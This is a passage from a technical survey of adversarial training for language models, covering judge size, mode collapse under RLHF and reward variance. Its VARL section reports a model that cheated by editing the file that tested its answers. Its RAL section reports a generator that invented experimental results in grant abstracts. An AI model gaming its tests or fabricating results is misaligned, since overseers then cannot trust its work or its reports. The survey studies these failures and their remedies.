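SeqGAN's generator was a small recurrent network. For sequences of 20 tokens, Yu and colleagues used a judge with 1,720 filters, each detecting a pattern in a window of 1 to 20 tokens. The artificial training set had 10,000 such sequences, or 200,000 tokens. According to the survey *Generative adversarial networks in time series* (2021), SeqGAN trained on batches of 64 texts.

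*DP-GAN* (2018), a GAN for writing reviews and dialogue, also used batches of 64. Its networks represented each word with 128 numbers and had a hidden state of 256 numbers. A standard recurrent layer (LSTM) of that size has about 400,000 parameters, not counting the tables that convert words to numbers and back.

| System | Generator (parameters) | Judge (parameters) | Generated texts per update |
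|---|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN, 2016 | Small recurrent network | Small convolutional network | 64 |
| ScratchGAN, 2019 | Recurrent network | Recurrent network | 512 to 768 |
| TextGAIL, 2021 | 117 million | 125 million | 8 or 16, including some human texts |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.3 to 175 billion | 6 billion | – |
| GAD, 2025 | 3 to 14 billion | Usually the same as the generator | 2,048 |
| RAL, 2026 | 0.6 to 32 billion | 0.6 to 235 billion | 512 to 1,024 |

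The hardware changed just as much. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained each ScratchGAN model on a single graphics processor, and Wu and colleagues trained TextGAIL on one with 11 gigabytes of memory, mostly in under a day. GAD's largest student took about 30 hours to train on 16 much faster processors.

### Four kinds of scale

"Scale" can refer to the size of the generator, the size of the judge, the number of texts in each update or the length of training, and each affects training differently.

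A larger generator, if well pretrained, writes good answers more often, so the policy gradient has something to reinforce. A larger judge can detect subtler differences between texts, but the generator learns little of value from them unless they are errors rather than harmless habits of wording.

ScratchGAN's large batches helped because they reduced noise. The random error in an average of N independent samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so increasing the batch from 64 texts to 1,024 cuts the error to a quarter.

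Longer training gives the generator and the judge more rounds to adapt to each other. The generator may first learn to match the length and format of the reference text, so the judge has to learn other ways to tell the two apart. But more rounds don't guarantee progress. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times between updates of the judge, the generator improved quickly at first, but then the undertrained judge began to give it misleading feedback.

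Early researchers often couldn't increase model size and batch size together. TextGAIL tested a much larger generator than those of earlier language GANs, but only with small batches, because the processor's memory limited how many texts Wu and colleagues could sample at a time. It used 16 texts per update, while ScratchGAN used 512, so TextGAIL's updates would be about 5.7 times as noisy if single texts varied equally in both systems.

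### How RAL works

Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), from Bou and colleagues at Edison Scientific, is the most direct test of judge size discussed here. The generator and the judge are separate models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. Within each of three tasks, the researchers kept the same generator and varied only the judge's size.

The training data contains prompts with reference answers but no reasoning. Each step works as follows:

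1. The generator writes several attempts at each prompt. Each attempt consists of reasoning and a final answer.
2. The judge reads the prompt and one final answer, without the reasoning. It outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one.
3. The probability that the judge gives to A becomes the generator's reward. An answer in the wrong format gets 0.
4. GRPO updates the generator.
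5. The judge trains on the generated answers and the matching reference answers, using the cross-entropy loss of the original GANs.

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to four attempts. GRPO subtracts their mean, 0.4, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.14, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. No program checks the answers during training.

One of RAL's two safeguards is the update gate, which pauses the judge's training when its accuracy exceeds a limit, so that the judge doesn't get too far ahead of the generator. In the multiplication runs that used a gate, the limit was 90% instead of the 75% used for other tasks, and pauses lasted at most 20 steps instead of 50.

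The second safeguard is a KL penalty for moving away from the starting generator, with a weight between 0.005 and 0.05 depending on the task. This is 5 to 50 times the weight in GAD and RARO, but still small. At a weight of 0.02, the penalty is about 0.14 for an answer that has become a thousand times as likely.

### Did larger judges help?

Bou and colleagues first chose tasks with checkable answers and used those checks only to measure the results. In the first task, a generator with 600 million parameters multiplied two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, a 1.7-billion-parameter generator had to write an arithmetic expression that reached a target number from three or four given numbers. In the last task, an 8-billion-parameter generator worked out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, which represents the molecule's structure as a string of characters.

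The table compares RAL with reinforcement learning from the checker and with supervised fine-tuning. Brackets give the size of the judge.

| Task | RAL, judge the size of the generator | RAL, largest judge | Checker as reward | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.861 (0.6 billion) | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.718 (1.7 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.858 | 0.449 |
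| Chemical formulas | 0.773 (8 billion) | 0.816 (32 billion) | 0.679 | 0.945 |

The multiplication and chemistry scores are the fraction of answers that were correct. Countdown-Code also gives 0.2 points for a well-formed answer that fails the test. If every answer were well formed, a score of 0.878 would mean that the generator solved about 85% of the problems.

Larger judges clearly helped on multiplication and Countdown-Code. On Countdown-Code, generators with smaller judges stopped improving or got worse, while the one with the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook the checker-trained model by step 4,000. On chemical formulas, the margins of error for the two judge sizes overlap, so the gain is less certain.

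Larger judges' scores also tracked the size of the generator's errors more closely. This can make a judge more informative than a checker that only marks answers right or wrong. If a generator solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail in 66% of cases, leaving the generator nothing to learn from the checker. A judge can still score a nearly correct answer above a wild guess. Bou and colleagues suggest this may be why RAL beat the checker on chemical formulas.

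On the other two tasks, RAL matched the checker but did not clearly beat it, since their margins of error overlap. RAL also trained for longer than the comparison models. Each model's reported score was its best during training, so RAL's longer runs had more chances to produce a high one.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven. The reference answers contain no reasoning steps, so fine-tuning taught the model to give a product immediately, while RAL let it reason first. On chemical formulas, where reasoning may matter less, supervised fine-tuning beat every version of RAL.

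The judge's prompt also gave hints on two of the tasks. For multiplication, it described the reference answers as exact products, and for Countdown-Code, it listed the rules for a valid solution. A larger judge may simply have been better at checking arithmetic. The chemistry prompt contained no such hint. As with RARO's math problems, the answers also left little room for style.

### Writing grant abstracts

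In the hardest experiment, a 32-billion-parameter generator wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals, given only their titles. The judge had 235 billion parameters and learned from about 20,000 real abstracts.

Evaluators saw a title with one real and one generated abstract and had to identify the generated one. The fooling rate is the share of comparisons they got wrong, so 50% would mean they were guessing. The evaluators were five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and people who had or were working toward a PhD in a biomedical field.

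| Source of generated abstracts | Language models fooled | People fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Generator before RAL | At most 4% | 44% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |
| RAL | 35% | 55% |

RAL made the abstracts much harder for language models to identify. The evidence that it made them harder for people to identify is weaker. RAL's rate of fooling people was 11 points higher than the starting generator's, but RAL's rate has a margin of error of 9 points. If the starting generator's rate is about as uncertain, the difference could be due to chance. The commercial models had not trained on these abstracts, so the comparison with them shows how well RAL imitates a particular kind of text, not that it writes better proposals.

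Training a generator to imitate real text can also reward it for making up results. Real abstracts often describe preliminary results, and the generator learned to do the same. In one example, it reported that a new treatment for kidney injury had outperformed an existing drug candidate in mice, although it had been given no data. A larger judge with source labels may get better at recognizing convincing abstracts, but it cannot check whether the experiment took place.

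Training was also unstable. The fooling rate fluctuated, and the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered as the generator found new ways to fool it. This continued even though the researchers trained the judge partly on old abstracts and smoothed its changes. Bou and colleagues acknowledge the instability but note that RAL recovered from its drops and beat the commercial models at several points in training. They tried only one judge size on this task, so the result doesn't show how much the judge's 235 billion parameters contributed.

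### When a larger judge made things worse

The opposite happened with GAD, the method for imitating a teacher's chat answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* normally used a judge the same size as the student. The table shows how roughly doubling the judge's size affected the GPT-4o scores.

| Student | Judge | Same prompt source as training | Average on other prompts |
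|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3 billion | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3 billion | 7 billion | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion | 14 billion | 50.5 | 49.9 |

On prompts from the training source, the smaller student scored 47.5 with supervised fine-tuning alone, so the larger judge removed most of GAD's gain. The larger student's score hardly changed. The GAD researchers conclude that the student and judge need to be evenly matched. They report no margins of error, so the small drops for the 7-billion-parameter student may be noise.

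### Why did the two experiments disagree?

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. An arithmetic answer is either right or wrong, and a larger judge detects mistakes better. A chat answer also has a tone, length and structure, so a larger judge may identify the teacher's answers by features that a small student can't reproduce or that don't affect quality.

The update gate is another possible explanation. RAL stops training the judge when it becomes too accurate, while the GAD paper describes no such limit. In GAD, a larger judge could therefore have gotten too far ahead of the student, much as the judge did when the student skipped its warm-up.

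Training length is a less convincing explanation. GAD's adversarial stage had fewer rounds between generator and judge, about 1,600 steps compared with the 4,000 that RAL's largest judge needed to overtake the checker on Countdown-Code. But GAD sampled more answers at each step, so its students generated about 3.2 million in total, compared with about 2 million for RAL by step 4,000.

The form of the reward also differed. RAL's reward is a probability between 0 and 1, while GAD's score has no limits. The difference survives even though both methods rescale rewards with GRPO. Suppose a judge gives four answers raw scores of −6, −4, −2 and 0:

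| Raw score | Advantage using the raw score | Probability | Advantage using the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −1.34 | 0.002 | −0.78 |
| −4 | −0.45 | 0.02 | −0.70 |
| −2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 1.34 | 0.50 | 1.69 |

With probabilities, the update mainly reinforces the one answer that might pass as a reference and hardly distinguishes the two worst. Raw scores make every gap count equally, and one extremely low score can dominate the update. A larger judge could produce more extreme scores, which would do more harm in GAD than in RAL. Bou and colleagues chose probabilities because training was more stable with them, but neither group tested both kinds of reward with judges of different sizes.

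Finally, GAD's judge normally starts as a copy of the student. A 7-billion-parameter judge can't be a copy of a 3-billion-parameter student, so changing the judge's size also changed its starting point. Running GAD's larger judge with RAL's update gate would show whether the judge was too large or had learned too fast.

### What scale can't explain

RLHF didn't need enormous models. Ziegler and colleagues used a model with 774 million parameters, and Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. On question writing, adversarial training improved the 400-million-parameter ColdGAN less than the 60-million-parameter one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that adversarial training would have become much more effective in larger models.

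A larger generator could even make the old methods less stable. When SeqGAN's method diverged on GPT-2, Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had too many parameters to update with a noisy policy gradient.

Larger judges also help outside adversarial training. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models let a policy improve further before its quality began to fall.

RAL's smallest setup is perhaps the strongest evidence that language GANs were not simply too small. Its generator and judge had 600 million parameters each, fewer than the model Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, and the generator still learned to multiply four-digit numbers correctly 86% of the time. But parameter count doesn't measure how much a model has already learned. RAL used Qwen3 models, which had far more pretraining than GPT-2 and could reason before answering, and multiplication gave the judge a clear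 difference to find. A language GAN of the same size in 2019 would have had none of these advantages.

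## Did mode collapse disappear?

RLHF models also lose variety, though mostly for a different reason than language GANs did. A GAN is trained to reproduce the full range of human text, so mode collapse is a training failure. RLHF's objective favors a narrow set of answers, so a policy can lose variety even when training works as intended. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers restored some of this variety by adding a co-trained discriminator.

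### Variety before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the stages of RLHF on summarizing Reddit posts. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on existing summaries, trained a reward model on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, and ran PPO with a KL penalty weight of 0.05.

The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and measured their variety in three ways. The first measure counted distinct word sequences. The second turned each summary into a vector and calculated the distances between the vectors. The third used a classifier to check how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another.

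They applied each measure within prompts, comparing the 16 summaries of one post, and across prompts, comparing one summary from each post. On the first two measures, the RLHF model was much less varied than the supervised model within prompts, but the gap was small across prompts. The models did not differ meaningfully on the contradiction measure in either case.

The small gap across prompts still suggests that the RLHF model tended toward one style whatever the post was about. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model but was at least as varied across prompts as the supervised model on the first two measures, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the loss of diversity. But best-of-16 stays close to the supervised model, at a KL divergence of about 1.8, and PPO may have moved the RLHF model farther from it.

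Kirk and colleagues also expected a heavier KL penalty to preserve variety, so they tried weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Heavier penalties led to less varied summaries for each prompt, and generally worse ones. The formula for the best policy predicts the opposite, because a heavy penalty should leave the policy almost identical to the supervised model. Kirk and colleagues give no explanation, but PPO may have ended far from the best policy.

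These results cover only summaries. In initial tests on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short outputs.

### Do different chatbots write the same thing?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for repetition in finished models. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and sampled 50 responses to each request. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Average similarities between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

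Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good but different answers to the same request would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) estimated this from pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Neither study collected human answers for comparison. The version of *Artificial Hivemind* cited here describes the unrelated responses as only a reference for the scale.

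The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The river appeared in 90% of the responses they collected from 43 open models. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave a similar prompt to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the responses used a river, and the rest were spread over many less common images. Responses to this prompt do concentrate on one image, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

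We can't tell from either study how much RLHF contributed, since both tested finished models whose training differed in many ways.

### Which training stage removes the variety?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training. The model's developers released it after every stage and in several versions. The Think version writes out its reasoning, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For each model, the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' vectors. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

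| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of Think's loss of variety. Likelihood training is supposed to preserve the variety in its data, but Think's fine-tuning data came from just two teacher models, so Think may have become narrow by copying them accurately. Kirk and colleagues' supervised model learned from summaries by many Reddit users, which may be why its outputs stayed varied until reinforcement learning began.

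Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so the last row doesn't show that RLHF is harmless. Instruct learned from preferences in the DPO stage, which lowered it by 23 points.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. The effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a language model used as a judge rated the fully trained models' stories above the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

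The result can also depend on the kind of variety measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the spread of next-token probabilities from the variety of finished outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

### How a slight preference becomes near-certainty

RLHF's best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means that people prefer it 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.02, the best policy multiplies its odds by

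exp(0.1 / 0.02) = e⁵ ≈ 148

so it gives the first answer 99.3% of the time and the second 0.7%. A user who asked 16 times would have a 90% chance of never seeing the second answer.

A real difference in taste has an even larger effect. If 60% of people prefer one joke and 40% another, their scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Even at Kirk and colleagues' weight of 0.05, the best policy would produce the first joke about 3,300 times as often as the second. It would almost never produce a joke that 40% of people prefer, even though the reward model had measured public taste correctly. Actual training often stops well before this optimum, so the imbalance is usually smaller.

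*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the best policy gives a nonzero probability to everything the reference model might do. This definition of collapse is too weak to be useful here. The second answer in the example still has a nonzero probability, although most users would never see it.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead traces the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty merely counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces that outcome. With this change and no KL penalty, the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would appear 53% and 47% of the time.

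### Do annotators prefer familiar text?

The calculation so far depends on a difference in reward, but two equally good answers should receive the same reward. One proposed source of a difference is "typicality bias", human annotators' tendency to prefer familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this bias as the reason RLHF and DPO often reduce variety, which would mean that part of the problem lies in the data rather than the training algorithm.

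To see the effect, suppose the reward model adds a small bonus for familiarity, α log ρ(y), where ρ(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model. Among equally good answers, the best policy is then proportional to

ρ(y)^(1 + α/β)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the exponent is 6. If the reference model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, the best policy gives them 92% and 8% of the time. The bias behind this shift is tiny, since the bonus would make annotators choose the more familiar answer only 51% of the time. The effect is like a low sampling temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

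Even without this bias, reward models can give equally good answers different scores. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments for each example and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when annotators disagreed about responses of similar overall quality. With a small β, even accidental differences between scores can matter.

Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 prompting method, is meant to work around typicality bias without retraining the model. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of one joke, and then draws one according to those probabilities. Because the prompt asks for several jokes, the model can't answer with only its most likely one.

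The stated probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method's original prompt with a plain request for many answers at once. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage was 78% with the original prompt and 93% with the plain request. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage was 89% and 92%, respectively.

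Either way, the models could still produce many answers that they rarely gave when asked for a single answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning, which didn't help. Some of the variety an RLHF model loses can therefore be recovered. A SeqGAN generator took no instructions, so if it had stopped writing about politics, nobody could ask it for a sentence about politics.

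### Is it the same failure as in GANs?

Researchers disagree about how closely GAN mode collapse is related to the problems seen in RLHF. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, calls RLHF's loss of variety analogous to the broader mode collapse of generative models. Others consider GAN mode collapse largely unrelated to what happens when a policy exploits a reward model. They point out that a GAN's discriminator keeps training on new samples, while the reward model in overoptimization experiments learns only from the original policy's answers.

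If a GAN's discriminator stays optimal as the generator changes, training can converge only when the generator matches human text, including its variety. GANs lose variety because unstable training and unsampled topics prevent the generator from reaching that match. RLHF, by contrast, would produce a narrow policy even with a perfect reward model and optimizer.

For the same reason, a policy can lose variety without overoptimizing. If it always tells the more popular joke, its output is narrow, but it isn't exploiting a mistake in its reward model.

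The two problems are still related, because both kinds of training score samples one at a time and make high-scoring samples more likely. The score for one story doesn't depend on whether the last 50 stories had the same plot. If researchers freeze a GAN's discriminator, its generator also has a narrow optimum. Bou and colleagues' policy collapsed in this way, writing almost only about Pacific oysters for a frozen judge.

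A co-trained discriminator can detect such repetition, at least indirectly, so it could be used to keep an RL policy's outputs varied while a separate reward is used for quality.

### VARL: a discriminator added to a quality reward

VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way*, multiplies a quality check by a discriminator's score:

R(y) = c(y) · D(y)

Here c(y) is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise, and D(y) is the discriminator's probability that a human wrote it. An answer that fails the check gets no reward, however human it seems, and one that passes gets a higher reward if it resembles the human examples.

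In the main test of variety, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories in response to Reddit prompts. The training set had 25,000 human stories. No program can check whether a story is good, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compare each generated story with a human one. The generated story passed if Gemini picked it. This check is closer to RLHF's preference labels than to the answer key of a math problem.

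The final evaluation used a different judge, GPT-5.5. VARL raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Reinforcement learning on Gemini's verdict alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but the stories were much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of those from people or the other methods.

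GPT-5.5 also labeled 200 stories from each model on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. Training on Gemini's verdict alone produced stories with the narrowest range of features, and they were the furthest from the human stories. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones. This test somewhat favors VARL, because its discriminator learned from short descriptions of each story's plot, characters, style and tone, which overlap with the features GPT-5.5 labeled.

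**Why the discriminator penalizes overuse.** Suppose half of the policy's passing stories are ominous, compared with 10% of human stories, and the discriminator looks only at tone. A perfect discriminator would give these scores:

| Tone | Share of human stories | Share of policy's passing stories | Discriminator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ominous | 10% | 50% | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 |
| Other | 90% | 50% | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 |

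An ominous story that passes the check scores about a quarter as much as any other passing story. The penalty would shrink if the policy wrote fewer ominous stories, and if 10% were ominous, both kinds would score 0.5.

*Right in the Right Way* derives the average reward for a perfect discriminator. If p(z) and π(z) are the shares of feature z in human stories and in the policy's passing stories, the average reward equals

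pass rate × (½ − ¼ Σ (p(z) − π(z))² / (p(z) + π(z)))

The second factor is 0.5 when the shares match and 0.40 in the ominous example. Once the discriminator has caught up, writing ominous stories half the time yields more reward than matching human stories only if it raises the pass rate by more than about 24%. VARL can therefore trade some variety for quality, but the pass-rate gain needed to justify the trade grows as the policy moves farther from human writing.

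The discriminator can't bring back something the policy has stopped writing, as in the earlier example of a generator that wrote only about sport. A pretrained model that starts with some variety is much easier to correct than one that has lost it.

When the discriminator was the only reward, the stories' features stayed close to those of human stories, but the win rate rose only slightly. The bug-fixing model described earlier also learned to resemble human work more easily than it learned to do the task well. With both the discriminator and unit tests as rewards, VARL raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept edits about as small as a human programmer's. Training on unit tests alone led the model to rewrite whole programs.

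The researchers also tried ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to keep the model close to the fine-tuned one, using weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. On stories, the heaviest penalty limited the gain in quality and still left the output less human-like than VARL's.

The contrast was larger on a version of Countdown in which the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. Without the discriminator, the model cheated more than 96% of the time at every KL weight. With VARL, it cheated 1% of the time, and the share of problems it really solved rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognize it. VARL worked even though 10% of the example solutions also contained cheating.

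A heavier KL penalty might have done better. If the fine-tuned model cheated only once in a thousand answers, a policy that always cheated would incur a penalty of 6.9β. At the heaviest weight tested, the penalty is 0.07, far less than the reward of 1 for passing the test.

Multiplying the rewards was important on this task. Suppose the discriminator gives a cheating answer 0.02 and an honest answer 0.6. If the rewards were added, cheating would score 1.02 and an honest failure 0.6, so the model would still do better by cheating than by failing honestly. When they are multiplied, cheating scores 0.02, an honest failure scores 0 and an honest success scores 0.6.

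VARL still has a GAN's weaknesses, and its developers say their engineering reduced the instability but did not remove it. They trained the discriminator only on answers that had passed the check, drew half of those from earlier in training, and paused its updates whenever its accuracy reached 80%. When the discriminator read full stories instead of short descriptions, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down.

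### The same remedy in music

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method for a model that plays chords to a live melody. The reward model scored how well the chords fit the melody. The policy learned to repeat a few simple chords, which fit almost any melody but are dull to play with.

GAPT adds a reward of −log(1 − D), where D is a discriminator's probability that the chords came from real music. Two chords repeated throughout are easy to tell from real music, so the repetition lowers the reward. The discriminator isn't given the melody, so the other reward has to make the chords fit it.

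GAPT also limits how fast the discriminator learns so that the policy can keep up. After a warm-up, the discriminator updates only when the policy's recent average for this added reward is above 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63.

GAPT produced chords that were more varied and fit the melody better than those from reinforcement learning without the discriminator. A KL penalty alone had not prevented repetitive chords. The researchers tested GAPT on recorded melodies, with another model playing the melody, and in live sessions with 12 expert musicians, who felt more in control of the music. Because GAPT adds its rewards instead of multiplying them, chords that fit the melody very well can receive a high total reward even when they sound unlike real music.

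## Can a reward model still stop giving a useful signal?

A reward model stops giving a useful signal when it scores all of the policy's likely answers about the same, even if it ranks them perfectly. Supervised fine-tuning makes this less common in RLHF. A reward model can also give a strong signal for the wrong thing, such as length. In experiments from 2023, longer answers accounted for between about half and nearly all of the reward that policies gained from RLHF.

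### When all the samples score alike

In a language GAN, the signal vanished when a near-perfect discriminator scored every sample close to zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the same thing happens with any judge whose scores vary too little across the policy's own answers. For rewards between −1 and 1, their bound is

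‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

Here V(x) is the policy's average reward on prompt x, and ‖∇V(x)‖ is the size of the policy gradient for that prompt. L is the length of the answer in tokens, and γ limits how strongly the network's outputs respond to a small change in its parameters. The bound shrinks with s, the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's answers. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The same bound holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates.

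The bound doesn't depend on the average reward. A policy whose answers all score 0.2 gets as little guidance as one whose answers all score 0.9.

Razin and colleagues looked for this problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text generation tasks, using GPT-2 and a small T5 model. On three of the tasks, many prompts had a low average reward, with almost no spread between samples. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the task is to answer questions about a passage, but the pretrained model often continued the passage instead, so all its samples got similarly low scores. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on such prompts less than on others.

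To rule out the possibility that the policy had just failed to sample a good answer, the researchers trained small classifiers, which have so few possible outputs that the exact average gradient is easy to compute. For some examples, the model had learned not to give the correct label. Reinforcement learning still failed to learn these labels in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly. For a simplified linear model, the researchers proved that reinforcement learning takes time proportional to at least 1/s², and supervised training at most log(1/s). With s = 0.001, these are 1,000,000 and about 7, before constant factors.

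They then tried several remedies on NarrativeQA:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate (best of three) | 0.053 |
| Higher temperature (best of three) | 0.077 |
| Bonus for entropy (best of three) | 0.080 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate enlarges the updates from every prompt, so prompts with little spread in reward still contribute almost nothing by comparison. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, but most of the added variety is useless.

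Supervised fine-tuning on just 1% of the labeled examples, for 40% of the usual training steps, was enough for the policy to later reach 96% of the reward it got after full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also added roughly 5 to 18 times as much reward after a supervised phase as without one. Supervised fine-tuning therefore helps RLHF partly by giving the judge answers that deserve different scores. These experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback, so they don't show how common the problem is in full RLHF.

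### Why an accurate judge can train a policy slowly

A judge's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, however far apart the scores are. If one judge scores three answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the two are equally accurate, but the first judge's scores have 1,600 times the variance.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

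variance^(−1/3)

where the variance is that of the judge's scores for the initial policy's answers, averaged over the training prompts. For the second judge above, this minimum time is about 12 times as long as for the first. In a simplified setting where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slow, while one that gets almost every comparison wrong can be fast. The bad judge only has to put one good answer far above all the others, and the policy must already write that answer sometimes.

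To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preferences. They trained other reward models on ArmoRM's choices, using different mixtures of the Pythia model's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a compressed version of ArmoRM, which ranked answers identically but gave them more similar scores. The table shows some of these reward models, with their scores on a common scale.

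| Judge | Variance of scores | Accuracy on policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed judge improved the policy's true reward much more slowly than the less accurate judges. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imperfect judges worked better than training directly on ArmoRM. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the judge's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of judges, including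 one the researchers deliberately compressed.

Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited their mistakes. In a second experiment, which used publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's score the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward rose less than with other reward models. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, because the same reward model can separate one policy's answers more clearly than another's.

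### Does normalizing the rewards solve the problem?

GRPO, the optimizer in GAD and RAL, divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards for that prompt:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If two answers get rewards of 0.1 and 0.2, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1 and 1. Rewards of 0.001 and 0.002 also produce advantages of −1 and 1 if ε is much smaller than their standard deviation. As Ma and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the update. Only the order and relative spacing of the scores affect it.

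SeqGAN's generator could therefore have received large updates from a discriminator that scored everything near zero. In the earlier example with scores of 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001, the third sample's advantage rises from 0.00075 to 1.73.

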